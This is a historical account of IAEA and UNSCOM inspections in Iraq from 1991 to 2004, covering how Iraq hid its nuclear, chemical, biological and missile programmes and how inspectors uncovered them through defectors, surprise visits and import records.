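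Routine inspections were also about six months apart, so Iraq could hope to take the fuel soon after one visit and have a bomb, or be close to one, when inspectors next came to count the fuel. The work fell several months behind schedule. By mid-January 1991 the recovery equipment was ready, but Iraq had only cut the ends off one fresh fuel element when allied bombing destroyed the building. Inspectors later judged that Iraq might have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining technical problems.

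Counting the fuel would not have warned inspectors that Iraq planned to divert it. Iraq had made preparations but had not diverted any before the bombing, so an inspector would have found it all there. The IAEA recovered all the fuel after the war but did not learn of the plan until Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995 and Iraq, fearing what he would reveal, released documents it had been hiding.

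### Eight weeks in 1991

Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building at Tarmiya almost by chance, firing a few rockets at it. Analysts had thought the site might make centrifuges or missiles. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of the building, and the coalition destroyed both Tarmiya and its twin site in large raids, still without knowing what they were for.

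After the ceasefire, the IAEA formed an Action Team of four senior staff and two clerks to run the nuclear inspections. In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in weapons. In a second, nine days later, it admitted to some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about, but did not mention the enrichment programme.

The first inspectors arrived on 14 May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Iraqi staff readily led them to the declared reactor fuel, some of which the staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqis had stripped the buildings, wrecked some of them further after the air raids and covered the traces with rubble brought from other places. The team also found burned records.

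Iraqi officials said that the plant at Tarmiya made transformers, but inspectors noticed that it had used far too much electricity for that and had rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq had buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant drew. According to Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq*, an Iraqi official also told a visiting team that year that huge magnets there were maintenance equipment for power stations. The first inspectors took photographs but left without knowing what Tarmiya was.

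While the inspectors were in Iraq, a man who said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project fled the country. Soon after the inspectors left, aerial reconnaissance showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Over the following weeks analysts saw similar objects buried, uncovered and moved again, and counted more than 20 of them on trucks. Veterans of the wartime calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. By comparing the engineer's story, the photographs and the discs, analysts could tell that Iraq had revived the wartime electromagnetic method and that the discs were parts of the magnets.

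Kay led the second team, which arrived on 22 June to look for the enrichment equipment. On 23 June it reached a military compound at Abu Ghraib, where reconnaissance indicated the equipment was. Guards refused to let the inspectors in, but the inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq admitted them on 26 June after UN protests, but by then the compound was empty.

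The inspectors had given Iraq at least six hours' warning of their earlier inspection attempts. On 28 June they drove to another military compound, at Fallujah, without giving any. Guards again refused entry but let some of the inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others raced some 30 km around the compound, through village markets and on to a motorway, and caught up with the convoy. In their rush, the drivers had left much of the equipment uncovered. Iraqi security men fired on the photographers and searched them, but the inspectors kept their film. When the UN demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled different trucks, and the inspectors spent two days recording that these were not the ones they had photographed.

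On 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspectors arrived, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work, but still maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Davis and Kay date this admission to May in one passage, but their narrative places it after the convoy chase, as does Thorne's chronology. Iraq also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had not reported. Its engineers then gave the inspectors drawings and seminars and helped them dig up equipment in the desert.

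Iraq continued to deny that it had tried to design a bomb. In September another team led by Kay searched two buildings in Baghdad, one of them across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. It found design reports, payrolls and purchase records. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers. One report described work on an implosion bomb, and in October Iraq acknowledged weapons research. It still hid the headquarters of its centrifuge programme, at Rashdiya on the edge of Baghdad. Defectors had named the site in 1991, and inspectors had made a cursory visit that summer, but Iraq did not admit its importance until 1995.

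### Borrowed specialists

IAEA inspectors knew how to measure nuclear material and quickly located the declared fuel, but they had much less experience of weapons or secret enrichment plants. At the request of the IAEA and UNSCOM, the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council nominated specialists in weapon design, enrichment and manufacturing to join the teams. Kelley came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and became a deputy leader of the Action Team in 1992. He writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that virtually all the American inspectors belonged to intelligence units of the US Department of Energy and were trained in both intelligence analysis and weapons technology.

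The specialists knew which details mattered. The IAEA had no centrifuge experts, so it borrowed them from the United States and from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco. These experts had been following Iraq's purchases for years and went to Iraq with the serial numbers of particular machines. In October, weapons experts joined the inspectors at Al Atheer, which Iraq described as a materials science centre. They examined suspected sites there repeatedly until they were confident that Iraq had been developing parts of a bomb. The team that raided the Baghdad offices included many people who could read Arabic, because they had to decide before dawn which few of thousands of pages to take.

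Expertise could also dispel false suspicions. The Badush Dam, then under construction near Mosul, was rumoured to be cover for a nuclear project. Nobody on the Action Team knew how to build a dam, so an engineer from the US Bureau of Reclamation joined an inspection and found nothing suspicious.

In return, the IAEA gave up some control. Governments briefed the inspectors in Bahrain on their way to Iraq, and some of the British and American inspectors learned much more than their colleagues about what to look for and where. The United States had also offered its own nuclear emergency team, which had aircraft and several hundred people on call. The UN did not use it, partly because inspections by the country that had led the war would have had little credibility. Even so, Kelley estimates that Americans made up about 90 per cent of the teams that raided the Baghdad offices.

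Relying on American intelligence also caused problems. The United States would not let inspectors keep its classified satellite pictures and gave them line drawings instead, with building numbers that American analysts had made up. The Iraqis saw the drawings and began using the same numbers in their answers. When inspectors later obtained Iraqi documents with the original numbers, Iraq refused to say which building each number referred to, and the inspectors often could not work it out.

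### Explaining the failure

Davis and Kay defend the IAEA's pre-war inspectors on legal grounds. They write that safeguards covered declared material, so the inspectors had no responsibility for the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection, but no member of the treaty had requested one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, also concludes that governments had not given the agency the political support or the money to look for hidden plants.

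Davis and Kay attribute the failure to inspectors' lack of authority, which explains Building 80 well. But the law was wider than they suggest, since the standard agreement covered all nuclear material. Kay had also been the IAEA's director of evaluation before he joined the Action Team, so he was defending a former employer. Legal limits also cannot explain how Iraq irradiated undeclared fuel in a reactor that inspectors were entitled to examine, though the small quantity may explain this.

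Findlay attributes the failure largely to inspectors' habit of checking only what states declared. IAEA staff assumed that no state would run a secret nuclear industry alongside its declared one. Some suspected that if they found cheating, governments or their own superiors would try to ignore it. Inspectors' reports were unsystematic and badly filed, which made it harder to spot oddities across several visits. Pursuit mentions press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraq's nuclear sites and Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions, none of which led to extra scrutiny.

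Habit explains why the IAEA did not ask to see the rest of Tuwaitha, but it is hard to separate from the legal explanation, because officials who expect a refusal have little reason to ask. As a cause of lag, habit belongs under both authority and know-how. It does not explain why American intelligence, which did not share it, also failed to recognise Tarmiya.

Some governments knew about parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and kept this from the IAEA. Western intelligence services had watched the centrifuge programme closely, according to Kelley, and European newspapers often discussed it. The United States also knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing large amounts of yellowcake. The agency was partly responsible for not knowing, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Davis and Kay think the agency would probably have rejected such information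 if anyone had offered it.

Lack of information is therefore a good explanation for why inspectors missed the centrifuges and Al Qaim. Under the standard agreement Iraq did not have to account for yellowcake it produced itself, but an inspector who knew about Al Qaim could have asked what the uranium was for. The explanation fails for the electromagnetic programme, because national agencies did not know about it either and so could not have withheld information about it. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error, shared by national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

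That error came from an unusual lack of know-how. The experts understood calutrons well and ruled them out for that reason. In RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (1991), a letter written that summer, the American energy analyst Amory Lovins complained that government experts were thinking about how they would make bombs themselves rather than how Iraq could. Thorne similarly writes that people who called the process obsolete had overlooked 46 years of progress in computers, magnets and particle accelerators. Even after inspectors had begun to uncover the method, some specialists still found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on one so unpromising.

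Albright's figures complicate this criticism, because they show that the sceptics were largely right about the technology. Iraq's separators broke down constantly and produced very little. But the sceptics wrongly inferred that Iraq would not try the method. Iraq could not easily buy anything better and did not much care about the cost, so it had good reasons to accept an inefficient method that its engineers could build at home. The same mistake affected export controls, which did not cover the equipment. A European foundry made iron cores for the magnets to specifications that Iraq had chosen to avoid suspicion. Davis and Kay leave open whether the size of Iraq's orders should have alerted someone.

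A lack of instruments contributed less to the failure. The IAEA had no satellites of its own, and reconnaissance pictures proved essential in 1991. But analysts had seen pictures of Tarmiya during the war and mistaken it for a centrifuge or missile plant. The pictures became much more useful once a defector told analysts what to look for.

It is hard to say how much any single remedy would have achieved before the war. A special inspection of Building 80 might have been enough, if Iraq had allowed it and someone on the team had recognised the machines. But inspectors would still have needed a reason to go to Tarmiya. In 1991 they gained sweeping legal rights, intelligence, reconnaissance pictures and expert colleagues within about three months, so it is impossible to tell from their success which of these mattered most. At Abu Ghraib they had all four and still found an empty compound, because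 Iraq had kept them at the gate for three days. At Fallujah they succeeded by arriving without warning and chasing the trucks.

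## UNSCOM's search for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, 1991–1998

UNSCOM's inspectors, who were responsible for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, had the same broad rights as the nuclear teams that chased the trucks at Fallujah. Iraq still hid its biological weapons programme from them for four years. They visited the programme's main factory in September 1991 and thought it odd, but could not establish what it had been for until 1995.

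### Rights of access

Iraq at first rejected the inspection rights that UN officials drafted in May 1991, but accepted them on 14 May after the Security Council put heavy pressure on it and implicitly threatened to resume military action. Iraq had no right to refuse an inspection, and inspectors could fly over the country and install monitoring equipment. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996).

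Iraq sometimes refused to let inspectors in. In July 1992 they tried to enter the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad after a tip that it held missile documents. Iraq kept them out for 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action. In March 1996 inspectors waited 18 hours outside an Irrigation Ministry building, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating papers by the time they got in. When reporters asked about a burning incinerator in the building, Iraq's ambassador to the UN replied that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". Even when Iraq cooperated, inspectors had to give 15 hours' notice to use a helicopter, so that Iraq could stand down its air defences.

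These delays lost evidence, but more often UNSCOM did not know where to go. Resolution 687 was supposed to prevent this by requiring Iraq to disclose everything first. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains its last full report on disarmament, records that Iraq later acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities.

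The table shows how much Iraq held back. The figures come from *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998), a briefing Butler gave as head of UNSCOM.

| Weapons | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational long-range missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional warheads for them | 18 | 83 |
| Warheads for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
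| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept missiles and chemical munitions, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It later told the Security Council that it had made no record of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it. That was untrue for at least some of the missiles, since Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of them in late 1995.

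In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof. It declared that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or certify that Iraq had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and that such a rule would make serious mistakes likely. Iraq's rule would have removed the advantage that a declaration gives to inspectors who know less. But under the Council's rule, which put the burden of proof on Iraq, Iraq could not clear itself if it really had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

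### Admissions that matched the evidence

Inspectors called Iraq's behaviour "cheat and retreat". When they proved a declaration was false, Iraq admitted what they had proved and announced its disclosure was now complete. According to Tucker, Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote their declarations to hide the rest. The declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments.

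Iraq first said it had lost several of its missile launchers in the war with Iran. In March 1992 it said it had secretly destroyed them in July 1991, and it took UNSCOM's experts to the site. The experts marked the spots with crosses visible from the air, then compared them with aerial pictures from the time of the supposed destruction. The pictures showed that nothing had happened there. In August 1997, after UNSCOM had presented its findings, Iraq changed the date to October 1991. Butler told the Council that Iraq had spent years coaching the people UNSCOM interviewed to support the earlier story.

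Iraq was less careful with some of its other explanations. In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of chemical or biological warheads at a place where Iraq had not reported destroying any. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted it had destroyed warheads there.

The clearest case of Iraq changing a declaration to fit the evidence concerns anthrax. Iraq had declared 25 biological missile warheads, including 5 with anthrax spores and 16 with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. In 1998 UNSCOM's laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven warheads. That July, Iraq suggested that there had been 16 anthrax warheads and 5 with botulinum toxin, but it offered no new documents. A senior Iraqi official said the botulinum figure came from mathematical reasoning and the laboratory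 results.

When a declaration agrees with inspectors' evidence, they normally have more reason to trust it, but not if the state has adjusted it to fit that evidence. UNSCOM and the IAEA eventually stopped telling Iraq everything they knew, so they could check its declarations against evidence it did not know they had. For example, Iraq produced a document to show that it had destroyed 15 warheads in the Nibai desert on 9 July 1991, but UNSCOM had an aerial picture of the site from that day that showed no warheads and no sign of any destruction.

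UNSCOM had difficulty keeping secrets. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio communications. Iraq also placed several spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. UNSCOM was slow to respond, partly because the UN was used to sharing information freely.

### The missing managers and the dryer at Al Hakam

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. That August it admitted to some military research at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, and said only ten scientists had worked there on defence against biological attack. Shortly before the inspectors arrived, Iraq had demolished the buildings housing the fermenters and a chamber for testing aerosols on animals, and covered the ground with fresh soil.

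UNSCOM noticed that Iraq's account of its biological weapons staff included top officials and technicians but nobody in between. The inspectors could spot this gap without knowing any biology, because they knew that a sizeable programme needs middle managers. They deduced that Iraq was hiding the names of many senior scientists, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked in the programme.

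Specialist knowledge was less helpful at Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq itself had disclosed the site in May 1991, describing it as a civilian plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, the first inspectors reported air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings set far apart, and signs that Iraq had built the plant in a great hurry. They also doubted that animal feed could justify the expense.

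They still found no proof. One laboratory tested several samples from the equipment and found no biological agents, because Iraq had cleaned all its production sites before the inspectors came. The plant also had very little biological containment, the barriers and air systems that stop dangerous microbes from escaping. The inspectors included some of the world's best specialists in biological warfare, but they assumed nobody would grow anthrax in such a place. Iraq had done so, accepting a risk to its workers that Western laboratories would not. The experts who ruled out calutrons had made a similar mistake.

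A spray dryer at Al Hakam raised further suspicion. Iraq said the dryer was for making a pesticide from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects. A crop pesticide has to settle on the leaves, but this dryer could make particles fine enough to stay in the air. Such particles suit a biological weapon because people can breathe them deep into their lungs.

Tucker treats the dryer as one of the clues that documents later confirmed, and Al Hakam was a weapons factory. But when UNSCOM sampled the dryers in 1996, it found no trace of any biological warfare agent, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had ever dried bacteria in bulk for weapons. The biological bombs that inspectors later dug up and tested contained liquid. The dryer had therefore probably played no role in the weapons programme, although it was good evidence against Iraq's cover story and was part of the reason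 inspectors reached the right conclusion about Al Hakam. It was poor evidence of what the factory had made.

### The balance of growth media

Iraq's purchases provided the evidence that finally ended its denial. Bacteria need nutrients, which laboratories buy as powders called growth media. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections by growing bacteria from patients' samples. Producing bacteria by the tonne requires much more.

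UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, which left 17 missing. According to UNSCOM's April 1995 report, as Tucker cites it, all Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, the missing media would have lasted about 80 years.

Iraq said that it had bought the media for hospitals and sent the missing part to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the Gulf War. UNSCOM could not inspect what had been in the clinics, but it could check whether the purchase made sense for hospitals. Media spoil quickly once a package is open, so hospitals buy them in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. The shipments also lacked the types that hospitals use most, and the types Iraq did buy were suitable for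 growing anthrax.

The calculation used import figures that foreign companies held and Iraq could not alter, along with a rough estimate of hospital needs that anyone could make. UNSCOM did not have to find a secret site or believe anything Iraq said about its weapons. In April 1995 it told the Security Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials and used them to make biological agents. On 1 July, after UNSCOM had confronted it with the evidence, Iraq admitted producing anthrax spores and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons.

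The method was much worse at showing how much Iraq had made. Butler reported in 1998 that Iraq had left some imports out of its declaration, including enough yeast extract to make three to four times as much anthrax as it had declared. Iraq replied that UNSCOM had confused these orders with orders for a forensic laboratory, which Butler called untrue. UNSCOM also thought that Iraq could have made at least double the 19,180 litres of botulinum toxin it had declared. These figures assume that Iraq used its growth media efficiently, so they cannot establish how much it made. Iraq claimed that some media had spoiled, some batches had failed and some of the stock had gone unused. UNSCOM considered the number of failed batches suspiciously high. In its final report, UNSCOM did not attempt a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance.

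Missiles were much easier to count than bacteria, which have no serial numbers and which a factory can grow in large batches from a single vial. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles, apparently all from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers. Iraq's records, some of which independent sources confirmed, accounted for 686 that it had fired in wars, tests or training. UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48 more. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the other 85, and inspectors dug up the remains of engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819, though they still wanted evidence about seven missiles that Iraq had built itself.

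### What the inspectors missed

Inspectors learned from the import figures that Iraq had made biological agents, but not all the places where it had made them. From 1991 they visited a plant at Al Dawrah, on the edge of Baghdad, that a foreign company had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock. They recognised that the plant could make biological weapons but judged it legitimate because Iraq had not modified the original design. In 1990 Iraq had stopped making vaccine there and started making botulinum toxin, a change that required little more than adding a few brick walls. Nobody took samples at the plant until 1995.

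Inspectors had also seen biological weapons without recognising them. In October 1991 UNSCOM's chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs. Some had black stripes and an unusual coating inside, which marked them as biological bombs, but the inspectors accepted Iraq's statement that they were chemical bombs. The following year, inspectors counted the fragments of missile warheads without realising that some had carried biological agents, because the chemical and biological versions looked the same.

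The inspectors were next to the evidence and had every right to examine it, so a lack of authority cannot explain these failures. They lacked the information they needed to interpret the stripes, and they did not use laboratory tests that might have revealed the rest. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* recommends that inspectors take samples routinely from the start, before they suspect anything specific. It also warns that a negative result can mislead inspectors and give the inspected state an argument in its defence, as the early samples from Al Hakam did.

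### The dispute over VX

VX, a nerve agent, is the most toxic chemical warfare agent known. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had only studied VX in the laboratory. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, mainly from records of the chemicals Iraq had bought. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and acquired about 650 tonnes of the chemicals needed to make more. It said that production had failed because the VX was unstable, that it had never filled a weapon with VX, and that it had destroyed its whole stock in 1991.

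UNSCOM could verify some VX production in 1987 and 1988 but none of Iraq's account of 1990. International experts who reviewed the case in February 1998 calculated that Iraq had had enough ingredients for 200 tonnes, about 50 times what it said it had made. Inspectors had also found traces of a VX stabiliser where Iraq said it had poured the agent on the ground, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that the VX had quickly decayed. The experts concluded that Iraq had been able to produce VX in quantity, which, like the finding on growth media, was a conclusion about what Iraq could have done.

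The question of whether Iraq had put VX into weapons depended on fragments of missile warheads, which Iraq had destroyed in 1991 and inspectors had dug up. Iraq said that the chemical warheads among them had held only alcohols, which it used in making sarin, another nerve agent. In 1998 a national laboratory found breakdown products of VX on some of the fragments. Iraq disputed the result. UNSCOM then collected other fragments and sent samples to three national laboratories. According to UNMOVIC, all three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, and that agent was not necessarily VX.

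UNSCOM interpreted the results more firmly. It quoted an expert panel that met in October 1998 and concluded that the presence of VX breakdown products conflicted with Iraq's declarations. The panel added that the findings from all three laboratories did not fit the claim about alcohols.

The later samples came from different fragments, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the original finding. One warhead may have held VX while another did not, and seven years in the ground may have removed the traces from some pieces. The decontamination compound shows that somebody had cleaned the warheads, but it does not point to VX in particular, because Iraq said it had also decontaminated biological warheads before destroying them. The evidence discredited Iraq's account but did not establish that Iraq had filled weapons with VX.

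Better procedures might have settled the matter. Inspectors had examined warhead fragments in 1992, six years before they took thorough samples. UNMOVIC later required at least two outside laboratories to analyse every sample independently. Iraq would receive one portion of each sample and the inspectors would keep another for reference, making it harder for either side to dismiss a result it disliked.

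### Hussein Kamel's defection

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, five weeks after Iraq admitted making biological agents. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, went to Amman to meet him. According to a German magazine report that Tucker cites, Kamel refused to speak in front of Ekeus's interpreter, whom he recognised as a spy he had planted in UNSCOM.

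Iraq feared what Kamel might reveal, so it led UNSCOM to a chicken farm outside Baghdad that supposedly belonged to him, where crates held some 40 tons of documents, photographs, computer disks and equipment. Iraq also admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents, and had produced agents at Al Dawrah and another civilian site.

The papers confirmed many of UNSCOM's suspicions but were much less complete than their quantity suggests. Only about 200 documents, out of more than a million pages, concerned biological weapons, and many of those were articles from foreign scientific journals. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had deliberately withheld certain kinds of document. The chemical files were more useful and gave inspectors a good understanding of Iraq's research on the agents it had produced in quantity.

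UNSCOM then told the Council that Iraq had very substantially misled it during its first four years, and that it had to revise positive conclusions about Iraq's compliance. It had generally reached those conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Shortly before July 1995, Iraq had given UNSCOM an ultimatum to close the missile and chemical files. If UNSCOM had agreed, it would have certified Iraq before Iraq had declared its production of VX.

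It would also have missed the J-1, a missile that Iraq secretly developed from about August 1991 until May 1993 and flight-tested six times. Iraq hid the project inside factories it had declared to UNSCOM, and told inspectors there that they were seeing work on a permitted missile with similar specifications. Staff removed or hid the J-1's parts before each visit. Iraq said it had never meant the missile to exceed the legal range limit of 150 km, but UNSCOM's analysts thought it could. Much like the calutrons at Tuwaitha, the J-1 had escaped notice at sites that inspectors regularly visited.

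Iraq had already admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin before Kamel left, because of the growth media, so UNSCOM's discoveries did not depend entirely on the family quarrel behind his defection. Tucker even suggests that exposing Iraq's lies created tensions in the government that may have contributed to the defection, though he offers no direct evidence. UNSCOM had already established by inference that Iraq made the agents, and it suspected that Iraq had put them into weapons. The inspectors learned of the filled warheads and bombs, and of the production at Al Dawrah, only after the defection.

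### How UNSCOM built its own expertise

UNSCOM began in some confusion, and until August 1991 it flew its teams to Iraq in a barely airworthy plane leased from the Romanian national airline. The specialists it borrowed from governments usually came for a couple of weeks at a time. They knew how to make weapons but not how Iraq made them or lied about them. Tucker therefore considers people who had served on several inspections especially valuable. They could notice small details at a factory with both civilian and military uses, and they remembered what Iraqi officials had said before. Interviewers returned to the same Iraqi scientists over several years and pressed them on inconsistencies, and even well-coached officials sometimes revealed something by accident.

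UNSCOM set up an Information Assessment Unit at its New York headquarters to combine inspection reports with suppliers' records and intelligence from governments. The growth media case depended on this kind of work because an inspector at Al Hakam could not have known what a foreign company had shipped in 1988. By 1996 the unit was choosing most of the suspect sites for surprise inspections.

UNSCOM also gained some control over its aerial photography. In September 1991 a U-2, a high-altitude American reconnaissance plane, began flying over Iraq on UNSCOM's behalf. UNSCOM told the United States which places to photograph and could keep the film, which it could not do with satellite pictures. Its analysts could compare pictures of a site over time and return to old ones when Iraq changed its story. But the United States still owned and flew the plane, and knew exactly where UNSCOM was looking.

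Long-term monitoring started late because Iraq did not accept it until November 1993. UNSCOM then monitored dozens of factories from a centre in Baghdad, using video cameras and inspections, and tracked Iraq's imports. For missiles, it adopted rules that were easier to check than range, which depends on the fuel and the weight of the warhead. One rule limited the body of a liquid-fuelled missile to 600 mm in diameter, which an inspector could check with a tape measure without arguing about the missile's range. Iraq never formally accepted the limit, but according to UNMOVIC it built no missiles that broke these rules while inspectors were present.

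After Kamel's defection UNSCOM began to investigate who had moved Iraq's weapons and documents, where they had hidden them and whether they were still doing so. This could reveal programmes that the inspectors did not know to look for, because the same people might be hiding several things. It also led UNSCOM to the organisations closest to Saddam Hussein. In March 1996 its inspectors waited 11 hours to enter a training centre of the Republican Guard, his elite troops. That June Iraq declared five military bases off limits, saying that searches would endanger national security, and aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. Iraq gave way after Ekeus came to Baghdad.

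The document searches occasionally produced useful evidence. In July 1998 an inspector at the Iraqi air force headquarters found a record of the chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer than Iraq had declared, so Iraq could have had 6,000 more left in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed. Iraqi officials took the paper from the chief inspector and would not return it. UNSCOM now knew that the starting figure for its chemical accounts was unreliable but could not correct it.

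### The cost of national intelligence

The secret intelligence that a few governments gave UNSCOM was less reliable than its prestige might suggest. UNMOVIC records that none of the sites inspected because of governments' tips about biological weapons proved to be part of the programme. Governments never named Al Hakam as a suspected site. Intelligence was more useful for missiles and nuclear equipment, especially at first, but after 1992 surprise raids repeatedly found nothing. In 1996, Tucker partly blamed Iraqi spying, which gave Iraq time to clean up some sites. In hindsight, other sites were probably empty because Iraq had already destroyed what the inspectors were looking for.

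Dependence on these governments also left UNSCOM open to the charge that it was working for Iraq's enemies. All its inspectors were under instructions to take no orders from their governments, but Tucker thought national interests influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. He argued that an international inspectorate needed its own sources and analysts in order to be politically independent of both the country it inspected and the countries that helped it.

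Investigating Iraq's concealment made the problem worse. To find hidden documents, UNSCOM had to learn how the Republican Guard and the security services moved and communicated. A government planning to bomb Iraq or overthrow Saddam Hussein would have wanted the same information. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999, a few weeks after the inspectors left Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes.

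The reports damaged UNSCOM's standing with governments that already wanted to end the sanctions, though they did not make Iraq's declarations any more truthful. The damage was important because UNSCOM's findings mattered only if the Security Council was willing to act on them. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments.

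## What inspectors could not confirm in Iraq, 1998–2004

When UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, they could not account for large quantities of chemical and biological weapons. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed almost all of them in 1991. Inspectors, who had missed existing weapons in the past, had been unable to confirm this destruction.

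### The secret destruction of 1991

Resolution 687 required Iraq to disarm under international supervision and offered it a reward for doing so. *Iraq Disarmed* (Ekéus, 2023) explains that under paragraph 22, the embargo on Iraqi oil would end once the Security Council decided that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations.

Iraq's leaders wanted to reach that point quickly without admitting much. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reconstructs their plan from Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Iraq would declare what the UN already knew about and destroy the rest before anyone found it. In the spring of 1991, Hussein Kamel told Jaffar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to declare only activities that were already known.

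The convoy chase at Fallujah, during Kay's inspection in late June 1991, seems to have led Iraq to destroy its hidden weapons. Several senior Iraqi officials told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated after the invasion, that the inspection triggered the order. By exposing the enrichment equipment, the inspectors therefore also led Iraq to give up weapons they had not yet found, but in a way they could not confirm.

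A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly quotes, found that Iraq had also destroyed most of the records that could have proved the destruction. Iraq hid other records because they would have revealed too much. For example, documents on the use and destruction of propellant for its Scud missiles would have supported its account, but they would also have shown that Iraq had made its own oxidiser, an ingredient of the propellant.

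In August 1998 Butler asked Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, for the original order of June–July 1991 and the reports on how officials had carried it out, according to a transcript of the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*. These were the right papers to ask for, but the order also covered what Iraq had decided to keep, so handing it over would have documented Iraq's deception.

### Two histories with one balance

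Imagine a state that made 1,000 chemical shells. Its records show that it fired 600 in a war, and inspectors watched it destroy another 250. What happened to the rest could be either of two things:

| | Rest secretly destroyed | Rest hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fired in the war | 600 | 600 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | 250 | 250 |
| Unaccounted for | 150 | 150 |
| Still in existence | 0 | 150 |

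Inspectors can fill in every row except the last. If the state shows them a pit containing the fragments of 90 shells, the remainder falls to 60, but the state could have hidden those 60. The wartime figure is also uncertain. If it is wrong by up to 10 per cent in either direction, the true remainder could be anything from 0 to 120.

A search can provide evidence that the balance cannot. Let *p* be the probability an observer gives to the hidden stock before a search, and *q* the chance that the search would find it if it existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the observer should now believe in the stock with probability:

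p × (1 − q) / [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden stock if one existed, and it found nothing. An observer who initially thought a stock was 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate to 29 per cent, but one who started at 90 per cent should drop only to 78 per cent. If the second observer also believes the state is so good at hiding things that the search had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should be 89 per cent, barely lower than before. A record of lying makes a hidden stock seem more likely and an empty search less informative.

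### What Kamel told the inspectors

On 22 August 1995, two weeks after his defection, Kamel met Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM for about three hours. Smidovich's notes, UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), record him as saying, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also gave the inspectors some of the credit, saying they were very effective and should not underestimate themselves.

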